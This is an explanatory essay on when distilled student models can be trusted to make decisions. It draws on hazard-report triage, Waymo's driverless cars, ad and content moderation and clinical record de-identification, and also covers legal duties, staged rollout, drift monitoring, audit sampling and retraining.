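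Suppose the software acts on a flag without waiting for anyone. It tells the owner to keep the kettle unplugged and holds the refund until the product safety team has looked at the case. A false alarm delays the refund, but staff can release it.

An error can be undone only if someone notices it in time. A customer who gets a pointless safety warning will probably say so, but one whose hazard report gets a standard reply about refunds may never write again. A student model's decisions to flag messages can therefore be reversible even when its decisions to dismiss them are not, so the company should approve the two separately.

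For dismissals that nobody checks, the limit on misses should depend on the harm they cause. Suppose that one missed report in 100 leads to an injury that a prompt reply would have prevented. At the teacher's miss rate of 5%, the 500 missed reports would lead to five injuries a month. To keep injuries to one a year, the system could miss only about eight reports a month, a miss rate of 0.083%. By the 3/n rule, showing that the miss rate is that low would require the system to catch about 3,600 independent hazards without a miss, and the company would have to find those hazards without using the models.

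Given these numbers, the student should not make the final decision on dismissals. It can still take messages out of the urgent queue, as long as an employee, a rule or a different model checks them for hazards.

### Waymo's onboard students

The robotaxi company Waymo uses a distilled model to drive cars with nobody at the wheel, where an error can cause a collision that can't be undone. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes large teacher models for driving, simulating traffic and criticising the driving. These teachers are too big to run in a car, or to simulate and evaluate hundreds of millions of miles, so Waymo distils them into smaller students. The onboard student generates the path the car will follow, so it isn't strictly a decision model, but it raises the same problem of when to rely on a student.

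According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate validation layer in the car checks each trajectory the student proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, acting as a "hard backstop". This layer is partly based on AI, so it can also be wrong.

The system also uses a larger vision-language model for unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, this model can suggest another route. Waymo found such models too slow for real-time control, so the larger model provides hints while the fast part of the system keeps driving. Unlike a message in the hazard cascade, which can wait for the teacher, a moving car has to act before the larger model responds.

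Waymo argues that a single network running from sensors to steering can't meet its safety standard. Competitors such as Tesla and Wayve are building such systems, and Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that strict standards favour Waymo, which has a long head start. The case for an independent check would apply to any student whose mistakes can't be reversed, whatever Waymo's motives.

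The published evidence on results is unusually extensive. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same cities:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
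| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo adjusts the human crash rates to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also adds an estimate of those not reported to the police. The human rates exclude freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The results therefore provide little evidence about other roads.

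Waymo's safety results are weaker for some cities and crash types than the totals suggest. It had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, but by the 3/n rule its true rate could still be as high as 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. In Austin, where it had none in 21.1 million miles, the upper bound is 0.14, just below the human rate of 0.17. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes than expected at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

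An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large benefit. It analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The study found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four markets, but a higher rate in Austin. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two analyses count different crashes over different years, so both could be right.

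All these figures measure the whole system, so they can't show how often the student proposes a dangerous path or how often the validation layer stops one.

### A rare situation that the totals hid

Waymo's cars had a low crash rate but repeatedly made errors around school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus with flashing red lights, then set off again before the lights went off. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations. In one, a car drove on while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

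Waymo said it had updated the software in every affected car by November 2025. According to the regulator, most of the incidents happened after that. On 9 November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*.

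The defect may have nothing to do with distillation, but it matters for anyone using a student because it shows that a system can have an excellent average record over hundreds of millions of miles and still repeat an error in one rare situation. A company that tests a repaired student only on the reported cases could also discover such an error after release.

Waymo used fallbacks in two other 2026 recalls when no fix was ready. In one, according to NHTSA, the software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on a higher-speed road. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps. In the other, cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. NHTSA reports that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. The hazard company could similarly send every message about power banks to staff until it has retrained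 the student on them.

### Advertising and content review

Google's student for offensive ads makes decisions that are mostly reversible. It runs after candidate ads are selected and before the auction that decides which of them to show. Kumar and colleagues report that the system handles about 100 billion pairs of searches and ads a day and that the student removes about one in 10,000. If that rate applies to all the traffic, it removes some ten million a day, far more than people could review. A wrongly removed ad loses one chance to appear, and another ad takes its place. Showing someone an offensive ad can't be undone, but it usually does less harm than an error that endangers people or their homes.

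Coarser filters and human reviews remove most of the bad ads before the student receives them. The teacher also regularly scores samples of live traffic to audit the student's answers. Kumar and colleagues warn that a failure of the earlier filters could overwhelm the student. They also say that the teacher and the search for rare examples work best in English.

The student reduced the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80%, but the paper doesn't give an absolute miss rate. The number could have fallen from 50 per million to below 10, or from 5 per million to below 1. The relative reduction is enough to justify replacing the older model, but a company deciding whether to remove another safeguard would need the absolute rate.

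A platform could also use a general decision model and escalate uncertain posts to people. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) measures how this would work if Jev decided only the posts where its confidence was at least 0.8. In these tests, Jev also received up to five similar posts and the decisions made on them.

| Decision | Share that Jev could decide | Accuracy on that share |
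| --- | --- | --- |
| Bluesky posts: safe or unsafe | 71.9% | 94.3% |
| Tweets: offensive or not | 54.6% | 85.5% |
| Six large Reddit communities: which rule, if any, a comment broke | 45.0% | 79.5% |
| Other social media posts: offensive or normal | 48.3% | 74.9% |
| A wider set of Reddit communities: which rule, if any | 41.0% | 67.6% |

The same threshold would let through about one error in 18 on Bluesky and one in three on the wider Reddit set. A platform could perhaps use Jev to hide Bluesky posts until someone appeals, but on Reddit Jev should only sort the queue.

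Detecting a violation is also easier than naming the rule. Given only the written rules of Facebook's hate-speech policy, Jev recognised 98.2% of violating sentences as violations, but picked the right outcome among 41 rules and "no rules broken" only 29.4% of the time. Adding earlier decisions raised the second figure to 51.6%. If the platform tells users which rule they broke, about half of those explanations could still be wrong.

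### Clinical records

Hospitals often have to remove names, dates and other identifiers from medical notes before researchers can use them. *SHIELD* (2026) distilled this task from Gemini 2.5 Flash into DeBERTa v3, a small encoder that labels the words in a note. *SHIELD* used Gemini as the teacher partly because it was cheap and fast enough to label a large training set.

The student found 88% of the identifiers, and 89% of the passages it marked were correct. It found fewer than its teacher in nearly every category. Its average across categories was 81%, because it did worse on some of the less common ones. It found 67% of web addresses, with a wide margin of 52% to 83% because the test contained only 82 of them.

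If notes contain ten identifiers each and the misses are independent, the student would remove all ten from only 28% of notes (0.88¹⁰). The student could still save time for a person who checks each note before release. It would be unsuitable for publishing notes automatically, because nobody can withdraw a patient's name once others have copied it.

Good test labels are also hard to get in medicine. *Distilling Knowledge in Gastroenterology* describes a distilled model that sorts polyps into four types. Its labels came from routine pathology reports at the Mayo Clinic, and the researchers did not assess how often different annotators would agree on them. If pathologists disagree on some types, some of the model's apparent errors reflect that disagreement, and the model may score well partly by copying one clinic's habits.

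When predictions affect a patient's care, it is more defensible for a model to advise than to decide. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* describes Lang1, a family of small hospital models that the researchers fine-tuned, and mentions no teacher model. The models' probabilities were well calibrated on five tasks. Their predictions of which patients would return to hospital were better than chance in every subgroup tested, but a model can achieve that and still perform much worse for one group than another. For predicting denied insurance claims, the paper recommends using the models to support decisions, with clinicians overseeing them.

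### Arguments for letting a student decide

A prompt answer can be more useful than a better one that comes late. Suppose unsafe products cause one injury for every 10,000 days of use after a customer reports a hazard. Staff would catch every report but take three days to reach each one. A student as good as the teacher catches 9,500 of the 10,000 reports and triggers a safety warning for each immediately. If nobody reads the other 500, each of those customers keeps using the product for 100 days.

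| Arrangement | Days of use after the report | Injuries a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff read everything after three days | 30,000 | 3 |
| Student warns at once, staff read the rest after three days | 1,500 | 0.15 |
| Student warns at once, nobody reads the rest | 50,000 | 5 |

The student model prevents most of the injuries when it flags messages before the staff read them, but it causes more when it replaces the staff. The argument from speed therefore justifies acting immediately on a flag, but not ignoring unflagged messages. The argument is much stronger where waiting is impossible, as in a moving car.

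Supporters also point out that people and large models make mistakes. It would be unfair to demand perfection from a student model when the alternative is a tired employee at the end of a shift. Waymo's crash figures support this argument better than any benchmark, because they compare the system with the drivers it replaces. Human experts can also be less reliable than they look. When Google tested the large model that judged its ad experiment on borderline cases, a panel of policy experts settled the disagreements between the model and individual specialists, and sided with the model more often.

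A student model and an employee can have similar error rates but make very different errors. An employee who doesn't understand a customer's message that "the plug has gone black" can ask what happened, and if the employee misreads it, a colleague may still interpret the next such message correctly. The student will probably make the same mistake again. The company should therefore compare the student with its actual staff on the same messages, count the harm from each type of error, and include the cases that the student or the staff would have referred to someone else.

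### Arguments against, and the best replies

A test set includes only the failures someone has thought of, so even a working system can miss a lot. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), annotators reviewed Bluesky posts similar to ones the platform had already moderated and judged nearly 35% to be unsafe posts it had missed. The share would be far lower among ordinary posts, but a platform would expect to do well on posts so similar to known violations. People who control the input can also influence the model's decision, so past performance is a weaker guide when they gain from a wrong answer.

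The best response is to limit the student to familiar situations and keep searching outside them. Waymo's restrictions on weather and freeways are an example. This works only when the software can recognise the boundary, and a new fault in an old kettle gives it no warning.

A defect in shared software can also repeat the same error in thousands of cars on the same day, while a distracted driver may pass one school bus. Defenders reply that a shared error is easier to correct than drivers' habits, because one update reaches every copy. That is an advantage, but the school-bus inquiry shows that an update can reach every car without fixing the problem. Releasing an update to part of the fleet first would limit the damage if it fails.

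For decisions about people, the hardest objection to answer is that the model gives no reasons. Willison hopes that nobody will use Jev to rank job applicants, because a single number could conceal "all manner of unseen bias". He expects such bias to be tricky to pick apart by experiment, and concludes that structured tests matter even more for these models than for ordinary language models. These tests at least cost little to run. An employer could change the name or address on otherwise identical applications and compare the scores, but this finds only the biases that someone thinks to test for.

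A better approach is to give the model a smaller task. *Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions Using an Automated Analysis of Colonoscopy and Histopathology* describes a system that recommends when patients should return after polyp removal. Small open-weight models only extract facts from the reports. Written rules based on clinical guidelines then produce the recommendation, and doctors can inspect both the facts and the rules. When the guidelines change, the hospital can update the rules without changing the models.

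The hazard company could split its question in the same way. One student would determine whether the message mentions smoke, another whether anyone was hurt, and a third whether the product was plugged in. A rule would then combine the answers, and staff could check each answer against the message. The extra steps add chances for error, and no rule can catch a danger that the questions don't cover, so the company should keep the overall hazard score as well.

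Earlier decisions can also partly explain the model's decision. If the software shows a reviewer the five similar cases the model received, the reviewer can judge whether they are in fact similar. Mazzoni and Failla caution that such precedents may carry old inconsistencies and biases into new decisions. Showing the precedents to a reviewer makes this problem visible but doesn't remove it.

### Legal requirements

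The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, places its strictest duties on uses it lists as high-risk. These include ranking job applicants, which is the use that worries Willison, as well as scoring people's credit and classifying emergency calls. A shop's filter for hazard reports isn't on the list.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Their providers must state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, guarding against excessive trust in its output, and overriding or stopping it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so naming someone who has no power to switch the model off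 would not be enough. The organisation must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. A company planning a release should check the current consolidated text of the Act, since older summaries may give either set of dates.

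Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies whether or not a system is high-risk. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract makes necessary, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

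Returning only a score doesn't avoid Article 22. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. Having an employee approve whatever the student recommends is therefore weak protection. Sending a customer a safety warning is unlikely to count as a significant effect, but automatically rejecting a large injury claim could.

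For US banks, the best-known guidance on model risk is SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. It calls for independent validation by people able to challenge a model's developers, a comparison of predictions with outcomes, an inventory of models, and clear responsibility for each one. It also calls for banks to validate models they buy. Supervisors can revise or replace this guidance, so a bank should confirm which version applies before relying on a student model for fraud or credit decisions. Separate US credit rules require lenders to give applicants specific reasons when they refuse credit, so a probability alone is not enough.

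US law on medical devices also makes explanations important. Some software that advises health professionals falls outside the definition of a device, but only if, among other conditions, the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. A student that shows only a risk of 0.93 would be unlikely to meet this condition. For AI that does count as a device, Food and Drug Administration guidance finalised in December 2024 explains how a maker can get planned changes, such as retraining, approved in advance. The plan has to describe the changes, how the maker will test them and what effect they may have.

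The hazard company has a more immediate duty. US product-safety law requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The Commission's rules treat a firm as knowing what it would have learned by investigating its complaints with due care. If forty customers write that the plug has gone black and the student classifies all forty messages as harmless, the company may still be treated as having known about the defect.

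## Introducing the model and watching it in use

A student that has passed its tests has not yet handled live messages in the company's software. The company can introduce it in three stages, each exposing more customers to its errors.

| Stage | Who decides | Move on when | Stop when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent running | the teacher, as before; the student's answers only go into a log | staff have checked a month of disagreements and the error rates match those in testing | messages reach the student damaged, or it misses a whole type of hazard |
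| Small share | the student, for 5% of customers | misses stay within the agreed limit for a month and staff have practised switching back | one serious report gets a standard reply, or the share flagged leaves its usual range |
| Full use | the student, with the old system on standby | a retrained version has passed the first two stages and can replace it | nobody can explain an alarm within a day |

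Engineers call the first stage shadow deployment and the second a canary release. Shadow deployment can reveal faults that offline tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports an experiment with robot software upgrades in which each repetition found about 17 cases of drift from policy and 8 of unstable retries that isolated tests had missed. The retry faults appeared only under live timing. The hazard company might similarly discover that its email software passes on only the first 500 characters of each message.

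In the second stage, the student handles about 500 hazards a month, or 17 a day, which limits the damage if it fails completely. The teacher should keep checking those messages after the student has acted, so that staff can quickly correct any misses the teacher finds.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends full use only after the team has tested both its monitoring and its procedure for returning to the previous model. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) adds that the team should restore the whole configuration, not just the model. If the team brings back the old student but keeps the new student's thresholds, it will be running an untested combination.

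Staging also delays good updates. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, compared ways of maintaining a model on 13 data streams. When they counted retraining as no worse than one wrong prediction, removing the canary stage improved the overall result on 11 of the streams. But they treated all errors as equally bad. The delay is easier to justify where one bad release could hide hundreds of hazard reports.

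### What the company can watch without knowing the right answers

Five signals are available every day without any new labels from staff:

| Signal | Usual value | What a change might mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input mix: length, language, product | last month's mix | a new product or market, or broken software |
| Share flagged | 1.86% | more hazards, more false alarms or damaged messages |
| Spread of probabilities | last month's distribution | a new base rate or unfamiliar messages |
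| Escalation rate | 5% | more messages that the student can't classify |
| Agreement with the teacher on a random sample | the rate during silent running | a change in the messages, the student or the teacher |

The share of cases a model flags can reveal a problem that a standard performance score doesn't show. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a malware detector that was trained on three months of files and then tested on later months without retraining. Its ability to rank malware above harmless files barely changed, and its AUROC never fell below 0.9986. But a threshold meant to give a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gave 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. Malware from families absent from the training data also grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's total, and the detector caught less of it.

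New misses are much harder to spot than new false alarms. If false alarms tripled, the company's flags would rise from 18,600 to 38,600 a month, which would be obvious. If the student dismissed 200 reports about a new power bank, the number of flags wouldn't change.

Roitman suggests an alarm that sounds when the calibration error over the last 10,000 decisions exceeds 5%. Computing that error requires knowing which decisions were right. Hazards are also so rare here that a student that scored every message near zero would not set off the alarm.

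It also helps to send the same few hundred messages through the system every day, because any change in the answers then comes from the model or the software. When Li repeated 1,080 cases a day later, five of Jev's answers changed although its version number was the same. The open-weight Laya gave identical answers to all 1,180 cases repeated on a second machine.

### Auditing the dismissed messages

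Only people who read dismissed messages, or later evidence such as an injury claim, can establish what the student missed. In the cascade described earlier, the student dismisses about 931,000 messages a month, including 400 hazards. A random audit of 1,000 would find

1,000 × 400 / 931,000 ≈ 0.43 hazards

on average. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − 400/931,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 35%, so roughly two audits in three would find nothing. By the 3/n rule, finding nothing is compatible with almost 2,800 missed hazards.

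*Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes the same problem at YouTube, where random samples often contained no videos that broke the rarer rules. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 100 positive cases. To find that many, the company would have to read about 233,000 dismissed messages, which would take more than 1,900 hours at 30 seconds per message.

Reading more messages near the threshold helps. Suppose 31,000 of the dismissed messages scored just below it and contain 300 of the missed hazards, while the other 900,000 contain 100. Staff read 500 from each group:

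| Group | Messages | Read | Hazards expected in the sample | Messages each one represents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near the threshold | 31,000 | 500 | 4.84 | 62 |
| Far below it | 900,000 | 500 | 0.06 | 1,800 |

The audit now finds about five hazards instead of 0.43. To estimate the total, staff weight each hazard by the number of messages it represents and add up the weights. Five hazards near the threshold and none elsewhere give an estimate of 310. Without the weights, five in 1,000 would give an estimate of about 4,700. The weighted estimate is unbiased because it averages 300 + 100 = 400, the true total, over many audits.

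The estimate is still imprecise, because a single hazard from the larger group adds 1,800 to it. Random sampling gives a standard deviation of 610 hazards, and this method lowers it only to 445. Liu shows that the most precise estimate comes from sampling each group in proportion to the square root of its expected share of hazards. In this example, staff would read about 240 messages near the threshold and 760 far below it. They would find half as many hazards, but the standard deviation would fall to about 400. The company therefore has to decide whether an audit is mainly for finding hazards or for counting them.

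Sampling by slice works well when the company suspects a particular weakness. If 5,000 dismissed messages concern power banks and 50 of them report hazards, reading 300 of the 5,000 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one hazard report. A random audit of 1,000 messages would include only about five on power banks.

Pinterest uses weighted samples every day to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that using a model's risk scores to choose the sample increased its share of violations 6- to 11-fold. In a simulation, making the scores less accurate widened the margin of error by up to 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value.

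Pinterest uses a large language model to label its samples, which makes them affordable, but when violations are rare, the model's false alarms can outnumber the violations it catches. Suppose the hazard teacher checks 100,000 dismissed messages, at a cost of $200. It would wrongly flag about 1,000. If it caught half of the 43 missed hazards, staff would have to read about 1,020 flagged messages to find 21 hazards. They would find far more hazards per message read than in a random audit, but would still miss the other half.

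Part of every audit should remain purely random, because the student may give its worst misses very low scores. Liu suggests a share between 10% and 50%. Staff should also finish the whole sample. If they start with the highest scores and run out of time, the unread messages will be mostly low-scoring, which can distort the estimate.

### How quickly classifiers go out of date

Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, measured how distilled students aged over most of a year. The task was to identify which of 102 web services had produced a piece of encrypted network traffic. The teacher was a group of five networks, and the student was 112 times smaller. Both trained on four weeks of traffic and received no updates. Abbasi also tested how well they separated known services from unknown ones, measured by AUROC:

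| Weeks after training | Student's F1 | Student's AUROC | Teacher's AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 | 0.90 | 0.854 | 0.869 |
| 11.5 | 0.85 | 0.846 | 0.841 |
| 19.5 | 0.75 | 0.818 | 0.815 |
| 35.3 | 0.69 | 0.793 | 0.784 |

Abbasi had predicted that the student would fall further behind its teacher at spotting unknown services, but the gap narrowed. It may not narrow when the teacher is a large language model. Abbasi's teacher learned from the same four weeks of data as the student, while a language model has been trained on text about swollen batteries even if the company doesn't sell batteries.

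Text classifiers also get worse over time, at very different rates. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes a classifier of Stack Exchange questions that declined gradually without retraining and recovered each time the researchers retrained it, every 13 weeks. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained models on past data and tested them on data from later years. Most models that sorted scientific papers into seven fields lost only about three points over up to 25 years. Among models that predicted star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews, those that were best at first declined fastest.

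On the reviews, the fast-declining models still had a lower average error in later years (at most about 0.82) than the steadier frozen encoders (at least 0.85). A company that retrains every few months can therefore reasonably pick the student that is most accurate now, although Holzinger and Colletti advise against choosing a model on its initial score alone.

### Four kinds of change

| Change | Example | Recalibrate? | Retrain? |
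| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New inputs | the first messages about power banks | not enough | yes, with labelled examples |
| New base rate | twice as many hazards of the usual types | yes | usually not |
| New policy | a lamp that "gets rather warm" now counts as a hazard | not enough | yes, with new labels |
| New or withdrawn teacher | the provider retires the model | yes, if the teacher handles escalations | only if the new labels are better |

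Until the company has retrained the student on new inputs, it can use the fallback described earlier and have staff read every message about the product.

If only the base rate has changed, the company needs the odds correction described earlier. Roitman cites research in which 50 labelled examples restored most of a model's calibration. With hazards at 1%, a random sample of 50 messages would contain at most one hazard about 90% of the time, so the company would need thousands of messages.

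When the policy changes, an employee can update the teacher's answers the same day by editing the policy text in its prompt. A narrow student doesn't get the policy as input, so it will keep applying the old definition of a hazard it learned in training until it is retrained. Lowering the threshold would flag more warm lamps, but also every other message with a similar score. The company has to edit the prompt, have the teacher relabel the training messages, and train the student again. It must also relabel the test set, or answers that correctly follow the new policy will be counted as errors. In the meantime, a rule can send messages about heat to the teacher.

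When a provider withdraws the teacher, a student on the company's own hardware keeps working, but the company loses its source of consistent new labels, its agreement check and possibly its second stage. Before the old teacher disappears, it and its replacement should label the same few thousand messages, and staff should settle the disagreements. Dobi and colleagues keep the model version fixed where they can and repeat their checks against expert labels whenever the version changes. An open-weight teacher avoids the problem because the company can keep a copy.

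### When to retrain

Retraining a model on a fixed schedule may work better than retraining it when an alarm detects a change. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) simulated models that stayed frozen between retrainings and could be retrained only a limited number of times. After a sudden change, models retrained on a fixed schedule were right 70.3% of the time, compared with about 61–62% for those retrained in response to rising errors or a statistical alarm. The fixed schedule was also more accurate when the change was gradual. The alarms did slightly better only when conditions kept switching back and forth, and that difference could be due to chance.

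Retraining when errors rose often used up the allowed retrainings on random noise before the real change came, while the statistical alarm often missed gradual changes. On fraud data, where 3.5% of cases were positive, the statistical alarm used all its retrainings on false alarms in 51 of 54 settings, and hazards are even rarer than fraud. The simulation used simple linear models and revealed the right answer immediately after each prediction, which the hazard company can't do. Delayed labels would probably make waiting for rising errors even less attractive. A reasonable plan is to retrain every quarter and also after a new product or policy.

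Sadeghian and colleagues warn that damaged data can look like a real change. If a software update cuts messages short, the student will flag a smaller share of them. The right response is to repair the software, because retraining would adapt the student to the damage. Checks on message length can detect the fault at once, while injury claims may take weeks to arrive.

Their own method retrains only when there are signs of change, enough fresh labels and a measured loss of accuracy. Otherwise it alerts a person. It made far fewer unnecessary retrainings than an alarm that triggers retraining automatically, but scored lower overall on most of the streams where the researchers had added changes themselves. Since training a student costs little, the company can train new versions freely and be strict about which ones it releases. Each new version needs its own thresholds and must go through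 silent running again.

### When the student selects its own training data

Once the student is in use, staff mostly read and label the messages it flags or escalates. If the company retrains on those labels, the student's decisions largely determine the next student's training data. Suppose the student dismisses every message saying that "the plug has gone black". Nobody labels these messages, so the next student learns nothing from them. Recording dismissed messages as harmless is worse, because each retraining then reinforces the mistake.

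Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to 2017 work on human decisions and to a related problem in medicine, where doctors confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they choose to test. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that repeatedly retraining a model only on accepted cases can leave it arbitrarily far from the right solution, even if its decisions don't influence how people behave.

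More labels don't necessarily make up for this selection. In a simulation in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026), a model trained on 3,342 labels, all from cases where an earlier answer had been right, scored 0.905. A model trained on 1,800 labels that included the failures scored 0.924.

The standard correction is to weight each labelled case by one divided by its chance of being selected. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes this method for fast models that filter cases for slower ones. Without a random audit, dismissed messages have no chance of being selected, so the correction fails for them. An audit of 1,000 gives each dismissed message a chance of about 1 in 931.

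A weight of 931 is fine for estimating an error rate, but in training it would let one unusual message dominate. It is better to use each hazard found in an audit as the starting point for a search of the logs, as when building the first training set. One report of a blackened plug might then lead to fifty that the student dismissed.
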